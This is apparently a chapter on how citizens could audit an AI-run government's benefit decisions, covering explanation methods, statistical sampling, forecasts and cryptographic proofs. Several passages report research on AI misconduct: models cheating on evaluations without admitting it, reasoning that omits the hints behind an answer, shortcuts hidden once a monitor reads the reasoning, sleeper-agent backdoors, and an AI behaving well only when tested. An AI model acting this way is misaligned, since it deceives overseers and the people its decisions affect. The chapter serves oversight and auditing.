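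Full AI control most resembles the authority of the Zande king's poison oracle. The oracle's verdicts were final, the state enforced them with its full power, and only the rulers could see when they conflicted. An AI has one advantage over the oracle in that it can leave a record of every decision. Zande commoners could not collect the verdicts and compare them, but citizens of an AI-run state could do so quickly if someone gave them the data.

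## Asking the system to explain its decisions

Someone who loses a housing claim will usually want to know why. Lazar argues that governments owe explanations to the whole political community. But an explanation can be fluent and detailed and still be wrong about how the system reached its decision. How much it proves depends on how it was produced and whether anyone can check it against the system.

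### Models that people can read

The easiest case is a model so simple that it needs no separate explanation. Suppose the imaginary state approves a housing claim if

2 × years resident − 3 × monthly income in thousands + 4 × dependants

comes to at least 0. A father who has lived there for two years, earns 4,000 a month and has one dependent child scores 4 − 12 + 4, which is −4, so the system refuses his claim. If the ministry publishes the rule, he can check the result on paper. He can also see what the ministry has assumed. A child counts for as much as two years of residence, and cancels out 1,333 of monthly income. He may think a child costs more than that, or that length of residence should not matter, and he can take either complaint to his member of parliament.

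The published rule also has to be the one the ministry uses. An auditor can test this by running last year's claims through the published rule and looking for any result that doesn't match the ministry's decision.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputes the objection, which ministries may raise, that readable models are too crude. One of her examples is a model that predicts whether a defendant will be rearrested within two years, using three short rules about age, sex and previous offences. It is about as accurate as the proprietary program COMPAS. One of the rules predicts rearrest for every man aged 18 to 20. Many people would consider that unfair, but at least they can see the rule and object to it.

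Rudin thinks the supposed trade-off between accuracy and readability often disappears when the data consist of meaningful facts such as income and age. The trade-off is harder to avoid when a system has to interpret photographs or free text. So before a ministry uses an opaque model to score claims, it should have to show that it tried a readable model and how much worse the readable model performed.

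### The smallest change that would have altered the result

If the ministry keeps its formula secret, or uses a model too complex to read, it can still tell the father what would have got his claim approved. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed counterfactual explanations of this kind, which give the smallest change to the facts that would have altered the result. They hoped these would help people understand a decision, find grounds to contest it, and learn what to do differently next time.

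The father needs four more points. He would get them with two more years of residence, one more dependant, or an income of about 2,667 a month instead of 4,000. All three answers are true, but none explains why the weights are fair.

There is no natural way to compare a child with two years of residence or 1,333 a month in income, so whoever designs the explanation has to choose a scale to decide which change is the smallest. Combinations also work, such as one more year of residence and an income of 3,333. The ministry can therefore choose among many true answers, and it may prefer the least embarrassing one, such as "wait two years", which sounds more reasonable than "earn a third less".

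Counterfactuals are easy to verify, since anyone with access can change the income on a copy of the claim and run the model again. They can also expose mistakes. If the father really earns 2,500 a month and is told he would have qualified at 2,667, he knows that the ministry has the wrong income for him. They are less dependable as advice, because the ministry may replace the model before his two years are up.

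Their main weakness is that they can leave out important facts. Suppose someone has secretly programmed the system to deduct four points from claimants in one district. A mother there who has lived in the country for four years, earns 4,000 and has one child would score 0 anywhere else and get her money, but in her district she scores −4. The ministry could truthfully tell her that an income of 2,667 would have reversed the refusal. An address in another district would also have reversed it, but she would have no reason to ask about that. An independent investigator who can choose which facts to change will learn much more than a claimant who has to accept the ministry's choice.

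### Explanations fitted afterwards

A ministry can also build a simple model to imitate a complex one and read the simple one instead. Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin (2016) introduced a well-known method of this kind, LIME, in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* To explain one decision, LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the case and records the complex model's output for each. It then fits a weighted sum to those results, giving most influence to the copies closest to the original. For a housing claim, it might show that income counted heavily against the claimant and that residence helped a little.

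Explanations can reveal faults in a system. Ribeiro and his co-authors deliberately trained a bad image classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not, so it learned to look for snow. Of 27 graduate students who saw a sample of its results, 10 trusted it. After LIME highlighted the parts of the pictures that the classifier had used, only 3 did.

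But the simple model only approximates the state's model. Rudin points out that if it matched perfectly, nobody would need the original. Suppose the two agree on 95 per cent of claims. Out of 1,000,000 claims a year, the simple model would give the opposite result on 50,000, and any reasons taken from it for those claims would support the wrong decision. Even when the two agree, the simple model may have reached the result in a different way. It might rely on income where the original relied on postcode, if people in poor postcodes mostly have low incomes.

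Dishonest officials could also exploit the method, as Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020; SHAP is another popular method for explaining models). They built a classifier that judged real defendants by race alone. The altered copies that LIME makes often look unlike real cases, so the researchers added a component to detect the copies and a harmless second model to judge them. LIME's explanations then mostly pointed to an irrelevant feature and missed race.

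An explanation of this kind is therefore more useful as evidence when an independent investigator produces it than when the ministry does. The investigator should also test the system with invented claims that it cannot easily distinguish from genuine ones.

### Reasoning that a language model writes out

Language models can explain themselves in words, so a claimant could ask one why it refused her claim. But the model generates its reply as new text after the decision, and the reply may not match what happened. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that all five models in one set of cybersecurity tests cheated. When testers asked about it, the models identified their behavior as wrong less than half the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). The institute does not think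 the models were trying to deceive anyone, but an inaccurate answer would still mislead a claimant.

Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This looks like better evidence because the model produces it while reaching the decision. Researchers have tested whether it mentions what drove the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether two models' written reasoning disclosed what had influenced their answers. They gave the models multiple-choice questions, first without help and then with a hint pointing to one of the answers, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favoured it. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint. The reasoning of Anthropic's Claude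 3.7 Sonnet did so only 25 per cent of the time, and that of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a longer explanation is no more likely to be complete.

The same researchers also trained a model in settings that rewarded it for following hints to wrong answers. It learned to follow the hints almost every time, but in most of the settings its reasoning mentioned them in fewer than 2 per cent of cases.

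Later results are better but vary widely. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the hint test on 12 models that anyone can download. The test used 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers, for a total of 41,832 runs. In 10,276 cases a model switched to an answer that a written hint had suggested, and in 69.7 per cent of those cases its reasoning acknowledged the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for the worst model to 89.9 per cent for the best, and larger models were not reliably better.

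These percentages also depend on how researchers measure them. Young used another AI model to judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint, and a second method of judging raised the overall figure to 82.6 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, almost twice its score in the Anthropic study, a difference Young attributes partly to more explicit hints. A ministry should be wary of a supplier that advertises a single score for how honest its model's reasoning is.

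The differences between hints matter more for a government. The model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning 79.4 per cent of the time when the hint was that someone had obtained the answer through unauthorised access, but only 35.5 per cent of the time when it was that the model itself had given this answer before. Suppose the imaginary state asks its AI to reconsider a refused claim and leaves the first decision in the file. The AI might refuse again because of the earlier refusal, yet write several paragraphs about income and savings without mentioning that refusal.

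Claimants may not see the reasoning. Using a cruder count of keywords, Young found that models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5 per cent of their reasoning but in only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. For one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement. Another possible explanation is that the instructions told them to select exactly one answer, and a short answer to a multiple-choice question would not normally discuss its sources. Still, a refusal letter is also a final answer, so a ministry that wants an accurate letter should keep the reasoning and compare the letter with it.

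In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that these tests are unfair to written reasoning, because reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete without being false. A model performs a huge number of calculations at once, and any account in sentences has to leave most of them out. The researchers tested three small models on cases where a hint had changed the answer, and at least 80 per cent of the explanations failed to mention it. When they replaced the reasoning in those cases with three dots, more than 20 per cent of the answers changed in many of their settings, and about 60 per cent changed in one. So the written reasoning often affected the answer even when it left out the hint.

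They also asked the models for many explanations of the same answer. When the hint came from a professor, one model had about a 90 per cent chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. The other two models stayed below 50 per cent, and extra attempts made little difference for the other kinds of hint. A model can reach 90 per cent even if it rarely mentions the hint. If only 15 per cent of its explanations did so, the chance that at least one of 16 would mention it is 1 − 0.85¹⁶, or about 93 per cent. An auditor could use repeated questioning to collect leads, but a claimant who receives one letter would probably get an explanation that left out the hint.

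Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission does not prove the rest of an explanation false. But if a claimant's letter describes her savings accurately and leaves out the official's note that changed the decision, she will spend her appeal arguing about her savings instead of the note.

Training can also make written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any product, that discouraged the model from taking shortcuts, meaning getting a good score without properly doing the task. This pressure also affected the model's written reasoning, which the grader could see. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less common in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share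 of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change.

Onora O'Neill's worry about officials who write for public view also applies to an AI system's written reasoning. If a newspaper found the words "claimant has a foreign name" in the benefit system's logs, the ministry might order its supplier to train the model until such sentences disappeared. The model might then go on treating foreign names the same way without mentioning them. It would be better to change how the model decides without directly training that reasoning. Google tries to do this, and *Gemini 4 Argon*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints its statement that it avoids training directly against the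 monitors that read its models' reasoning.

Governments also depend on their suppliers' design choices. *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* (Understanding AI) reports that OpenAI changed its models' architecture so that they can do more computation before writing each piece of their reasoning. The change seems to make the models more capable, but it may leave overseers with less to read. More generally, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) found that visible reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what advanced models are doing.

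### Looking inside the model

If the written reasoning may leave out what mattered, auditors might prefer to examine the model's calculations directly. Anyone with a copy of the model can record every number it computes, but working out what the numbers mean is difficult. Interpretability is the field of research that studies this problem.

Researchers could use a simple tool called a probe to find out whether the benefit model detects a claimant's nationality. They would record the model's internal activity on many claims from citizens and many from foreigners, average each group, and subtract one average from the other. If the result lets them sort new claims correctly, the model's internal activity contains information about nationality. But this would not prove that nationality affected any decision, since the model might infer it from a birthplace in the file and never use it. To test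 that, researchers have to alter the relevant activity and see whether the decisions change.

Researchers once hoped to produce a full map of the concepts in a model. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how that hope faded in 2024 and 2025. Different teams that mapped the same model got different results. A pattern that researchers had labelled "God" might also appear when the text was vaguely awe-inspiring or had no logical connection with religion. For practical work such as detecting lies, simpler methods generally did at least as well as the maps. A government auditor who relied on such a map could easily conclude that a model had used nationality when the pattern meant something much vaguer.

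Two leading teams have since set more modest goals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, December 2025) explains that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, whose team used to aim mainly at understanding models fully and now concentrates on work that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models write down less of their thinking. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out the steps.

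Lindsey reports that the team has used its methods to investigate real incidents, including cases in which Claude attacked outside computer systems. Such investigations often depend on finding out what the model was "thinking" when it acted. They are probably the most useful thing the research can offer a government today. If the benefit system suddenly refused 400 claims from one town, investigators with access to the model could look for what those claims had triggered inside it, form a theory, and test it by changing the claims.

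The tools are also improving. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a better version of a technique that lists the concepts a model represents partway through its calculations. If the list for a refused claim included "fraud", an auditor would have something to follow up, especially if the written reasoning never mentioned it. But they ask readers to treat the result like preliminary findings at a lab meeting, so it falls well short of evidence that could settle a dispute over someone's rent.

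No method can yet give an auditor a complete account of why a large model refused a claim, or certify that the model has no hidden aims. The teams that found the hidden goal in Anthropic's experiment also had the model's training data, so their success may not be due entirely to examining its internals. Auditors who find nothing may have looked in the wrong place. They also need access to the model, which a government that rents its AI from a foreign company may be unable to give them. The government would need to secure that access in the contract before the system starts deciding claims.

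### What caused a decision and what justifies it

A perfect account of the model's calculations could establish that the father's income caused the refusal, but he also wants to know whether 4,000 a month should disqualify a parent with one child. The model's internal activity cannot answer that. Someone has to justify the weights, perhaps by comparing them with local rents and the cost of raising a child, and identify who had the authority to choose them.

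A good justification can also misstate the cause of a decision. Suppose the AI refuses a woman's benefit claim because her file resembles those of people who committed fraud, then writes that her savings are over the limit. If they are, the refusal is correct under the rules, and she can confirm it from her bank statement. The actual cause makes little difference to her claim, but it may matter a great deal to other people. If the AI checks savings closely only when a claimant has a foreign name, every letter it sends may be accurate while other claimants with the same savings are paid. Only a comparison of many claims would reveal this.

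The cause of a decision matters more when the rules leave room for judgement. If the law only requires "fair weight" for the woman's circumstances, a model can write a plausible justification for either result, and she cannot tell whether the reasons in her letter decided the case or the model made them up to fit the result. The experiment with switched photographs suggests that human officials also make up reasons afterwards, but that does not justify building a system that can do so a million times a year.

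A ministry can sometimes avoid the problem by dividing the work. A language model could read the payslips and family records and fill in three numbers, and the published scoring rule could then determine the result. Parliament would have to justify the same rule that produced the decision. The model might still misread a document, but the father would not need to understand the model to notice that it had counted one child when he has two.

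## Testing its results without seeing its reasoning

An auditor can check whether the AI in the imaginary state decided a housing claim correctly, even if she can't see its reasoning. She collects the payslips and bank statements, applies the published rules herself and compares her answer with the AI's. How many claims she checks and how she picks them determine what she can conclude about the whole system, and finding no errors can be less reassuring than it seems.

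### Re-checking a sample of decisions

If auditors draw 3,000 of the year's 1,000,000 decisions at random and find no mistakes, the system may still make mistakes. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* warns surgeons that an operation that has not yet harmed anybody may still do so, and recommends a rule that the statistician Hanley published in 1983. If n cases show no failures, we can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/n.

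If the AI gets a fraction p of its decisions wrong, the chance that one random decision is right is 1 − p, and the chance that n of them are all right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n. For 3,000 clean cases the limit is 0.001, or one wrong decision in 1,000. If the AI's error rate were higher than that, a random sample of 3,000 decisions would be clean less than one time in 20.

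The total number of claims hardly affects the upper limit on the error rate. In a country with 100 million claims, a sample of 3,000 with no errors gives the same limit of 0.1 per cent, although 0.1 per cent would then be 100,000 people.

The calculation assumes that auditors never miss a mistake. If they notice only half of them, the limit doubles to 2,000 wrong decisions. The calculation also assumes a random sample, so the ministry must not choose which claims are audited. Nobody should draw the sample until the AI has finished deciding, or the people running the AI could take special care over the claims auditors would check.

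A clean sample can also miss a small group that the system treats badly. Suppose 500 of the year's claimants live in women's refuges, and the AI wrongly refuses all of them because they have no lease. A sample of 3,000 would contain 1.5 of these claims on average and would have a 22 per cent chance (0.9995³⁰⁰⁰) of containing none. Auditors who suspect such a problem should take a separate sample from the group, and in this case even five claims would be enough to reveal it.

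Random checks are worse still at finding rare faults. If the system misbehaves in one claim in 100,000, a sample of 3,000 has only about a 3 per cent chance of containing an example (1 − 0.99999³⁰⁰⁰). To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one, auditors would need to check about 300,000 claims. At ten minutes each, that would take 50,000 hours a year, or roughly 30 full-time auditors.

Whether to hire auditors for random checks depends on how serious the fault is. If the AI decides a million cases a year, a fault in one case in 100,000 affects ten of them. If ten people get their rent a week late, the money would be better spent on something else. If the AI orders ten families out of their homes for no reason, hiring the auditors might be worth it. But random checking is an expensive way to look for rare, serious faults. Auditors will usually do better to follow up complaints, examine odd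 payments and invent difficult claims that might provoke a mistake.

### Why 95 per cent accuracy can be bad

Governments like to publish a single accuracy figure, which can be very misleading when what they are looking for is rare. Suppose that 1 per cent of the 1,000,000 claims are fraudulent, and the AI flags 90 per cent of the fraudulent claims and 5 per cent of the honest ones.

| | Fraudulent claims | Honest claims | Total |
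|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,000 | 49,500 | 58,500 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 940,500 | 941,500 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

The AI is right about 9,000 fraudulent claims and 940,500 honest ones, which is about 95 per cent of the 1,000,000 claims. But 49,500 of the 58,500 people it flags, or about 85 per cent, are innocent. Honest claimants outnumber fraudsters by 99 to 1, so a 5 per cent error rate among them produces far more flags than the real fraud does.

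If 1 per cent of claimants are guilty, a program that never flagged anybody would be 99 per cent accurate but would catch none of them. For even half of the people it flags to be guilty, the AI would have to cut the share of honest claimants it flags from 5 per cent to about 0.9 per cent, or no more than 9,000 people.

The harm from these mistaken flags depends on what happens next. If an official phones to ask for another bank statement, the ministry has inconvenienced 49,500 honest households, but if the flag stops the payment, those households may be unable to pay their rent. Real welfare agencies have done comparable damage. The ministry should therefore publish all the numbers in the table and say what a flag leads to.

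It can fill in the table only if it also investigates a random sample of the claims the AI did not flag. Otherwise it will never learn about the 1,000 fraudsters who got through, and the AI will appear from its records to catch everyone.

### Testing policies

Policies are harder to check, because no rule book gives the right rent cap and a government usually tries a policy only once. If evictions fall after the AI caps rents, they might have fallen without the cap.

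A government can at least require the AI to publish forecasts before a policy takes effect, and have someone else score them afterwards. A common method is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose the AI gives an 80 per cent chance of fewer than 20,000 evictions next year. Its score is (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, if that happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and anyone can get 0.25 by always answering 50 per cent.

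Exaggerating worsens the AI's expected score under this method. If the AI's real estimate is q and it publishes p, its expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². This simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q.

Forecasting contests show that AI systems can build a public record in this way. In September 2026 they took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). Metaculus also compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points a question, a statistical tie, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points.

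These records are useful evidence because the contestants don't choose the questions and mostly can't influence the answers. An AI that governs might do both. If it had forecast fewer than 20,000 evictions for the year, it could make the forecast come true by delaying the paperwork for a few hundred until January. It could also make thousands of forecasts and publicize only the accurate ones. An independent body should therefore choose the questions, and record and score every forecast.

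Even a perfect record of this kind doesn't show that the AI's policies worked better than the alternatives would have. Suppose the AI forecasts 18,000 evictions with a rent cap and 25,000 without one. The government adopts the cap, and there are 18,000 evictions. The first forecast was right, but the AI's case for the cap was that it would prevent 7,000 evictions. That claim also depends on the second forecast, which nobody could check once the cap was adopted.

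Officials can test an AI's policy with a randomized trial. Suppose the AI proposes paying housing benefit straight to landlords, and the state has 200 districts. Officials pick 100 districts at random to start this year, and the others wait until next year. Since the districts were chosen by chance, any large difference in evictions between the two groups is probably due to the policy.

The size of effect the trial can detect depends on how much eviction rates already vary between districts. If their standard deviation is 10 per 10,000 households, the difference between the two groups of 100 districts will have a standard error of 10 × √(1/100 + 1/100), or about 1.4. An effect has to be roughly twice that size, about 3 evictions per 10,000 households, before anyone can distinguish it from luck. The trial should therefore show whether the AI was right if it promised a reduction of 7, but the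 state has too few districts to test a promised reduction of 1 in a year.

Few ministries can introduce a policy everywhere on the same day, and drawing lots is a fairer way to choose which districts go first than political connections. People in the later districts may still complain about waiting. A more serious problem is that some policies affect districts that haven't adopted them yet. If the AI capped rents in half the districts, landlords might invest in the other half instead, and comparing the two halves would exaggerate the cap's effect. And a state can't try out a new currency or a peace treaty in 100 districts.

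Where a trial is impossible, other AI systems can at least redo the calculations. Parliament could give the same data to systems from three different developers and have each estimate what the policy would cost. If the governing AI estimates 2 billion and the others estimate about 3.5 billion, parliament can ask about the discrepancy, even if none of its members understand how any of the models work.

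Agreement between two systems is harder to interpret than disagreement, because both may have made the same mistake. Suppose the state's AI and a second system each make yes-or-no decisions on a million housing claims and get 3 per cent wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on only 900 claims (0.03 × 0.03 of the total). They will disagree on 58,200, and officials who re-check those will find 29,100 of the state AI's 30,000 errors. But if the systems learned from similar data and share half their errors, they will disagree on only 30,000 claims, and officials will find 15,000 of the state AI's errors and miss the other 15,000.

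The ministry can find out whether the two systems' mistakes are related by re-checking 3,000 of the claims on which they agree. It should expect about 3 errors if the mistakes are unrelated, and about 46 if the systems share half of them.

### Togo's cash aid

Togo let a model that few people could understand choose who would get money, and researchers compared its choices with those of alternative methods. In April 2020, soon after the country's first Covid-19 cases, the government launched Novissi, an emergency programme that paid each recipient about $10 every two weeks by phone. The government had no register of who was poor, and the last census, in 2011, had recorded nothing about household wealth. At first, Novissi paid people around the capital who were listed in the voter register with informal occupations.

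The government used machine learning to extend the programme to poor rural areas, as Aiken, Bellue and colleagues describe in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022). Satellite images helped to identify the 100 poorest cantons, the country's smallest administrative areas. A second model then estimated how poor each phone owner was from records of their phone use. It had learned the connection between phone use and poverty from a survey of subscribers.

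There was enough money for 29 per cent of the people in those cantons. The researchers used a survey of 8,915 phone users there to estimate who the poorest 29 per cent were, and counted how many of them each method would have missed. They did the same for an imaginary nationwide programme, using an older household survey.

| Method of choosing recipients | Poorest missed, rural programme | Poorest missed, nationwide simulation |
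|---|---|---|
| Machine learning on phone records | 53% | 50% |
| Poorest occupations | 59% | 48% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger areas) | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |
| Informal occupations, as in the first phase | 78% | 76% |
| Detailed household survey of everyone | No data | 37% |

The model missed 53 per cent of the poorest people, but every other method available for the rural programme missed more. A critic who saw only the 53 per cent figure would probably have wanted to scrap the model. The comparison is also relevant to Cynthia Rudin's advice to try a readable model first. Anyone can understand a rule that pays the people who spent least on their phones, but in the rural programme it was barely better than a lottery. Nationwide, though, a simple rule that gave the money to agricultural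 workers would have done slightly better than machine learning.

The 53 per cent figure may make the model look better than it is. In the rural survey, the researchers estimated poverty with a formula instead of measuring it directly, and they had trained the model to predict that formula's result. The survey also covered only phone users, so it left out people without a phone, who could not get the money at all.

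J-PAL's *Mobile Phone Data Compared to Household Surveys to Evaluate the Impact* describes a randomised trial of whether the payments helped, with 49,083 people in Togo's Savanes region in 2020 and 2021. In *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2023), recipients who answered a survey reported better food security and mental health, and felt better off. But when the researchers used machine learning to estimate the effect from phone records, they did not find similar benefits, although related methods had been fairly good at predicting who was poor. A government that had relied on its own model to evaluate the programme might have cancelled aid that was working, so whoever tests an AI's policy needs a measure that doesn't come from the AI.

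The method has not performed best everywhere. In Afghanistan, researchers used phone records to try to identify very poor households. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review, reports a score of 0.68 for machine learning, compared with 0.73 for a list of the household's possessions and 0.71 for a measure of its consumption. The score is the chance that a method will rank a random eligible household as poorer than a random ineligible one, so guessing would score 0.5.

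*Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) compared targeting methods in Bangladesh and Togo and found that detailed household surveys were the most accurate. Phone records were still better value when the budget was small compared with the number of households to screen. If a survey costs $4 a household, for example, screening 200,000 households costs $800,000, which is a small share of a $20 million aid budget but most of a $1 million one. The researchers estimate that phone records would do the most good in up to 30 per cent of countries' social assistance programmes. An opaque model suited Togo in 2020 partly because the country had few alternatives.

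### Proving that everyone got the same rule

All of these tests assume that the ministry uses the system it says it uses, which a claimant can't easily check. An official might have overridden the AI in her case, or run a different version in her district. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) point out in *Accountable Algorithms* that publishing the rule does not remove this doubt. The ministry also can't publish everybody's bank statements to prove that it followed the rule, so the paper proposes using cryptography.

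The method starts with a commitment. The ministry puts its rule through a mathematical function that produces a short code, and publishes the code. Nobody can work out the rule from the code, and the ministry can't later produce a different rule that matches it. The ministry commits to the facts of a claim and to the decision in the same way. It then publishes a zero-knowledge proof that applying that rule to those facts gives that decision. Anyone can check the proof without learning the rule, the facts or the decision.

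If every claimant's proof refers to the same A, the ministry applied the same rule to all of them. If the ministry had to publish A months before the claims came in, it could not have tailored the rule to particular people. If a claimant sues, a court can order the ministry to open the envelopes. If the ministry can't, the court will know it cheated, but not how.

A ministry can prove that a calculation is correct without showing it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains one of the main techniques, called sumcheck. The ministry claims that a huge number of terms add up to a certain total. The checker sends it a random number, and the ministry must reply with a formula that fits both the claim and the number. Each round halves the problem, so a sum of about a billion terms takes only 30 rounds. A ministry that lied about the total would have to guess the random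 numbers in advance, and would almost certainly fail. Other techniques keep the details of the calculation hidden.

Kroll and colleagues apply their method to the lottery through which the United States offers 50,000 immigrant visas a year. Some applicants suspected that the government rigged it, and winners risked reprisals from people who assumed the winners had worked for the Americans. In the lottery for 2012 visas, the government at first announced wrong results, partly because of programming errors. Publishing the code would not have let anyone check the results, because the program took its random numbers from the computer's operating system and nobody could rerun it to get the same winners. Kroll and colleagues would generate all the random choices from one recorded starting number, made by combining several sources that no single party controls. The government could then prove, without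 naming applicants, that it had drawn the winners properly.

This proof shows only that the ministry applied its rule consistently, so a cruel rule can pass as easily as a kind one. It also assumes that the facts in the claim are correct. If a clerk records a father's income as 4,000 when he earns 2,500, the ministry can still prove that it followed its rule.

*Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes using such proofs to let the public audit whether a government is obeying its secret laws. That would be better than secret laws with no audit. But citizens would know only that the government was following some rule, which is hardly enough to judge whether it governs legitimately.

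A savings limit takes a few lines of code, while a large language model does billions of calculations for every word. Until recently, that many calculations made proofs impractically slow. Xia and colleagues report that an earlier system needed almost 15 minutes to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what a model does.

In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that proves a given reply came from a given model. It works on a model with 400 billion parameters. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), FlashProve handles about 110 tokens (pieces of words) a second on one graphics processor, and an ordinary computer can check the proof in about 20 seconds. Making the proof takes 72 to 94 times as much processor time as running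 the model. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) notes that an earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on the same model.

FlashProve can handle only 1,024 tokens at a time, too few for most housing claims. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes another system that can handle 16,384. For a model with 32 billion parameters, it proves a 4,096-token request in 92.5 seconds on one processor, for about 6.4 cents. At that rate, the imaginary state could prove all 1,000,000 of its decisions for $64,000 a year, using three processors running day and night. If each file had 16,384 tokens, the state would need about 13 processors. Either would be a small expense for a national housing programme.

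The proofs would restrict which model the state could use, however. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's parameters. The state would produce that many in about a week, so it would have to use a model whose parameters are already public. In both systems, the proofs are also for a version of the model that calculates only with whole numbers. Sable's version picks the same most likely next token as the original at about 86 per cent of positions. The ministry would therefore have to use the whole-number version for real claims, and its auditors would have to test that version.

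*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to remove the need for a special version of a model by proving replies from models as companies normally run them. One proof took about 450 seconds for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

Other methods take less computation but give weaker guarantees. Special chips can certify which program they ran, but citizens have to trust the manufacturer, which may be in another country. Several companies could run the same model and compare results, which works if at least one is honest. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes committing to the whole calculation but revealing only the values along a path through it. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof of a model with 7 billion parameters. This spot check can miss a change outside the path, but a ministry that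 cheated often would probably get caught.

In an AI-run government, these proofs may be most useful for showing that the model deciding claims is the one auditors examined. Kroll and colleagues mention American voting machines that ran uncertified software because officials wanted the latest updates. If the proof also covers the AI's standing instructions, nobody can quietly add a line telling it to refuse claims with incomplete bank records. But a proof can't reveal a bias that was in the model from the start, such as one that secretly favours its makers.

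### What good results leave open

Suppose trials proved that one housing policy would keep 10,000 more families in their homes, while another would let 15,000 young adults move out of their parents' homes. Citizens could all accept both figures and still disagree about which policy to choose. Testing an AI can show that it is good at achieving its goals, but citizens still have to decide whether those are the right goals.

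The choice of test can also hide a disagreement about goals. The researchers in Togo counted a mistake whenever one of the poorest people missed out on aid. By that standard, the programme's original rule, which favoured informal workers, did worse than a lottery. But the government had adopted that rule in the capital to help people the lockdown had forced to stop working. Someone who shared that aim would have counted different mistakes and might have found that the rule worked well.

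Good results also go out of date. When the phone model in Togo, or the data it used, was about 18 months old, its precision fell by 10 to 14 per cent, and it lost nearly all of its advantage over choosing poor areas. A model's overall error rate can rise when the mix of cases changes, even if it handles each kind of case as well as before. Suppose the benefit AI gets 0.5 per cent of employees' claims wrong and 8 per cent of self-employed people's, whose incomes are harder to work out. If 5 per cent of claimants are self-employed, it makes 8,750 mistakes a year. If a recession raises that share to 15 per cent, it makes 16,250. An auditor's certificate that was accurate before the recession would then understate the error rate.

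The hardest problem is that a system may behave differently when someone is testing it. Volkswagen programmed its diesel engines to do this, and they passed official emissions tests for years while polluting far more on the road. The paper "Sleeper Agents" describes models trained to put security flaws in code only when the prompt gave a particular year, so tests using another year would have missed the sabotage.

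Checking real decisions after the AI has made them is a good defence against an AI that behaves well only when tested, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. The ministry can first commit to all of the year's decisions, and auditors can then roll dice in public to choose which to re-check. The AI can't behave well only for the sample, because the sample is chosen after it decides.

If the AI would change its behavior only after something that has not happened yet, such as the opposition winning an election, no sample of past decisions would reveal this, however large it is. Auditors would have to keep checking after the election, and parliament would need to be able to switch the system off if the results changed.

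## Checking that wrong decisions can be challenged and corrected

If the AI in the imaginary state gets 3 per cent of housing claims wrong, auditors can estimate the error rate from a sample, but nearly all of the 30,000 wrong decisions will still stand. The claimants need contestability, the ability to challenge a decision and have it corrected.

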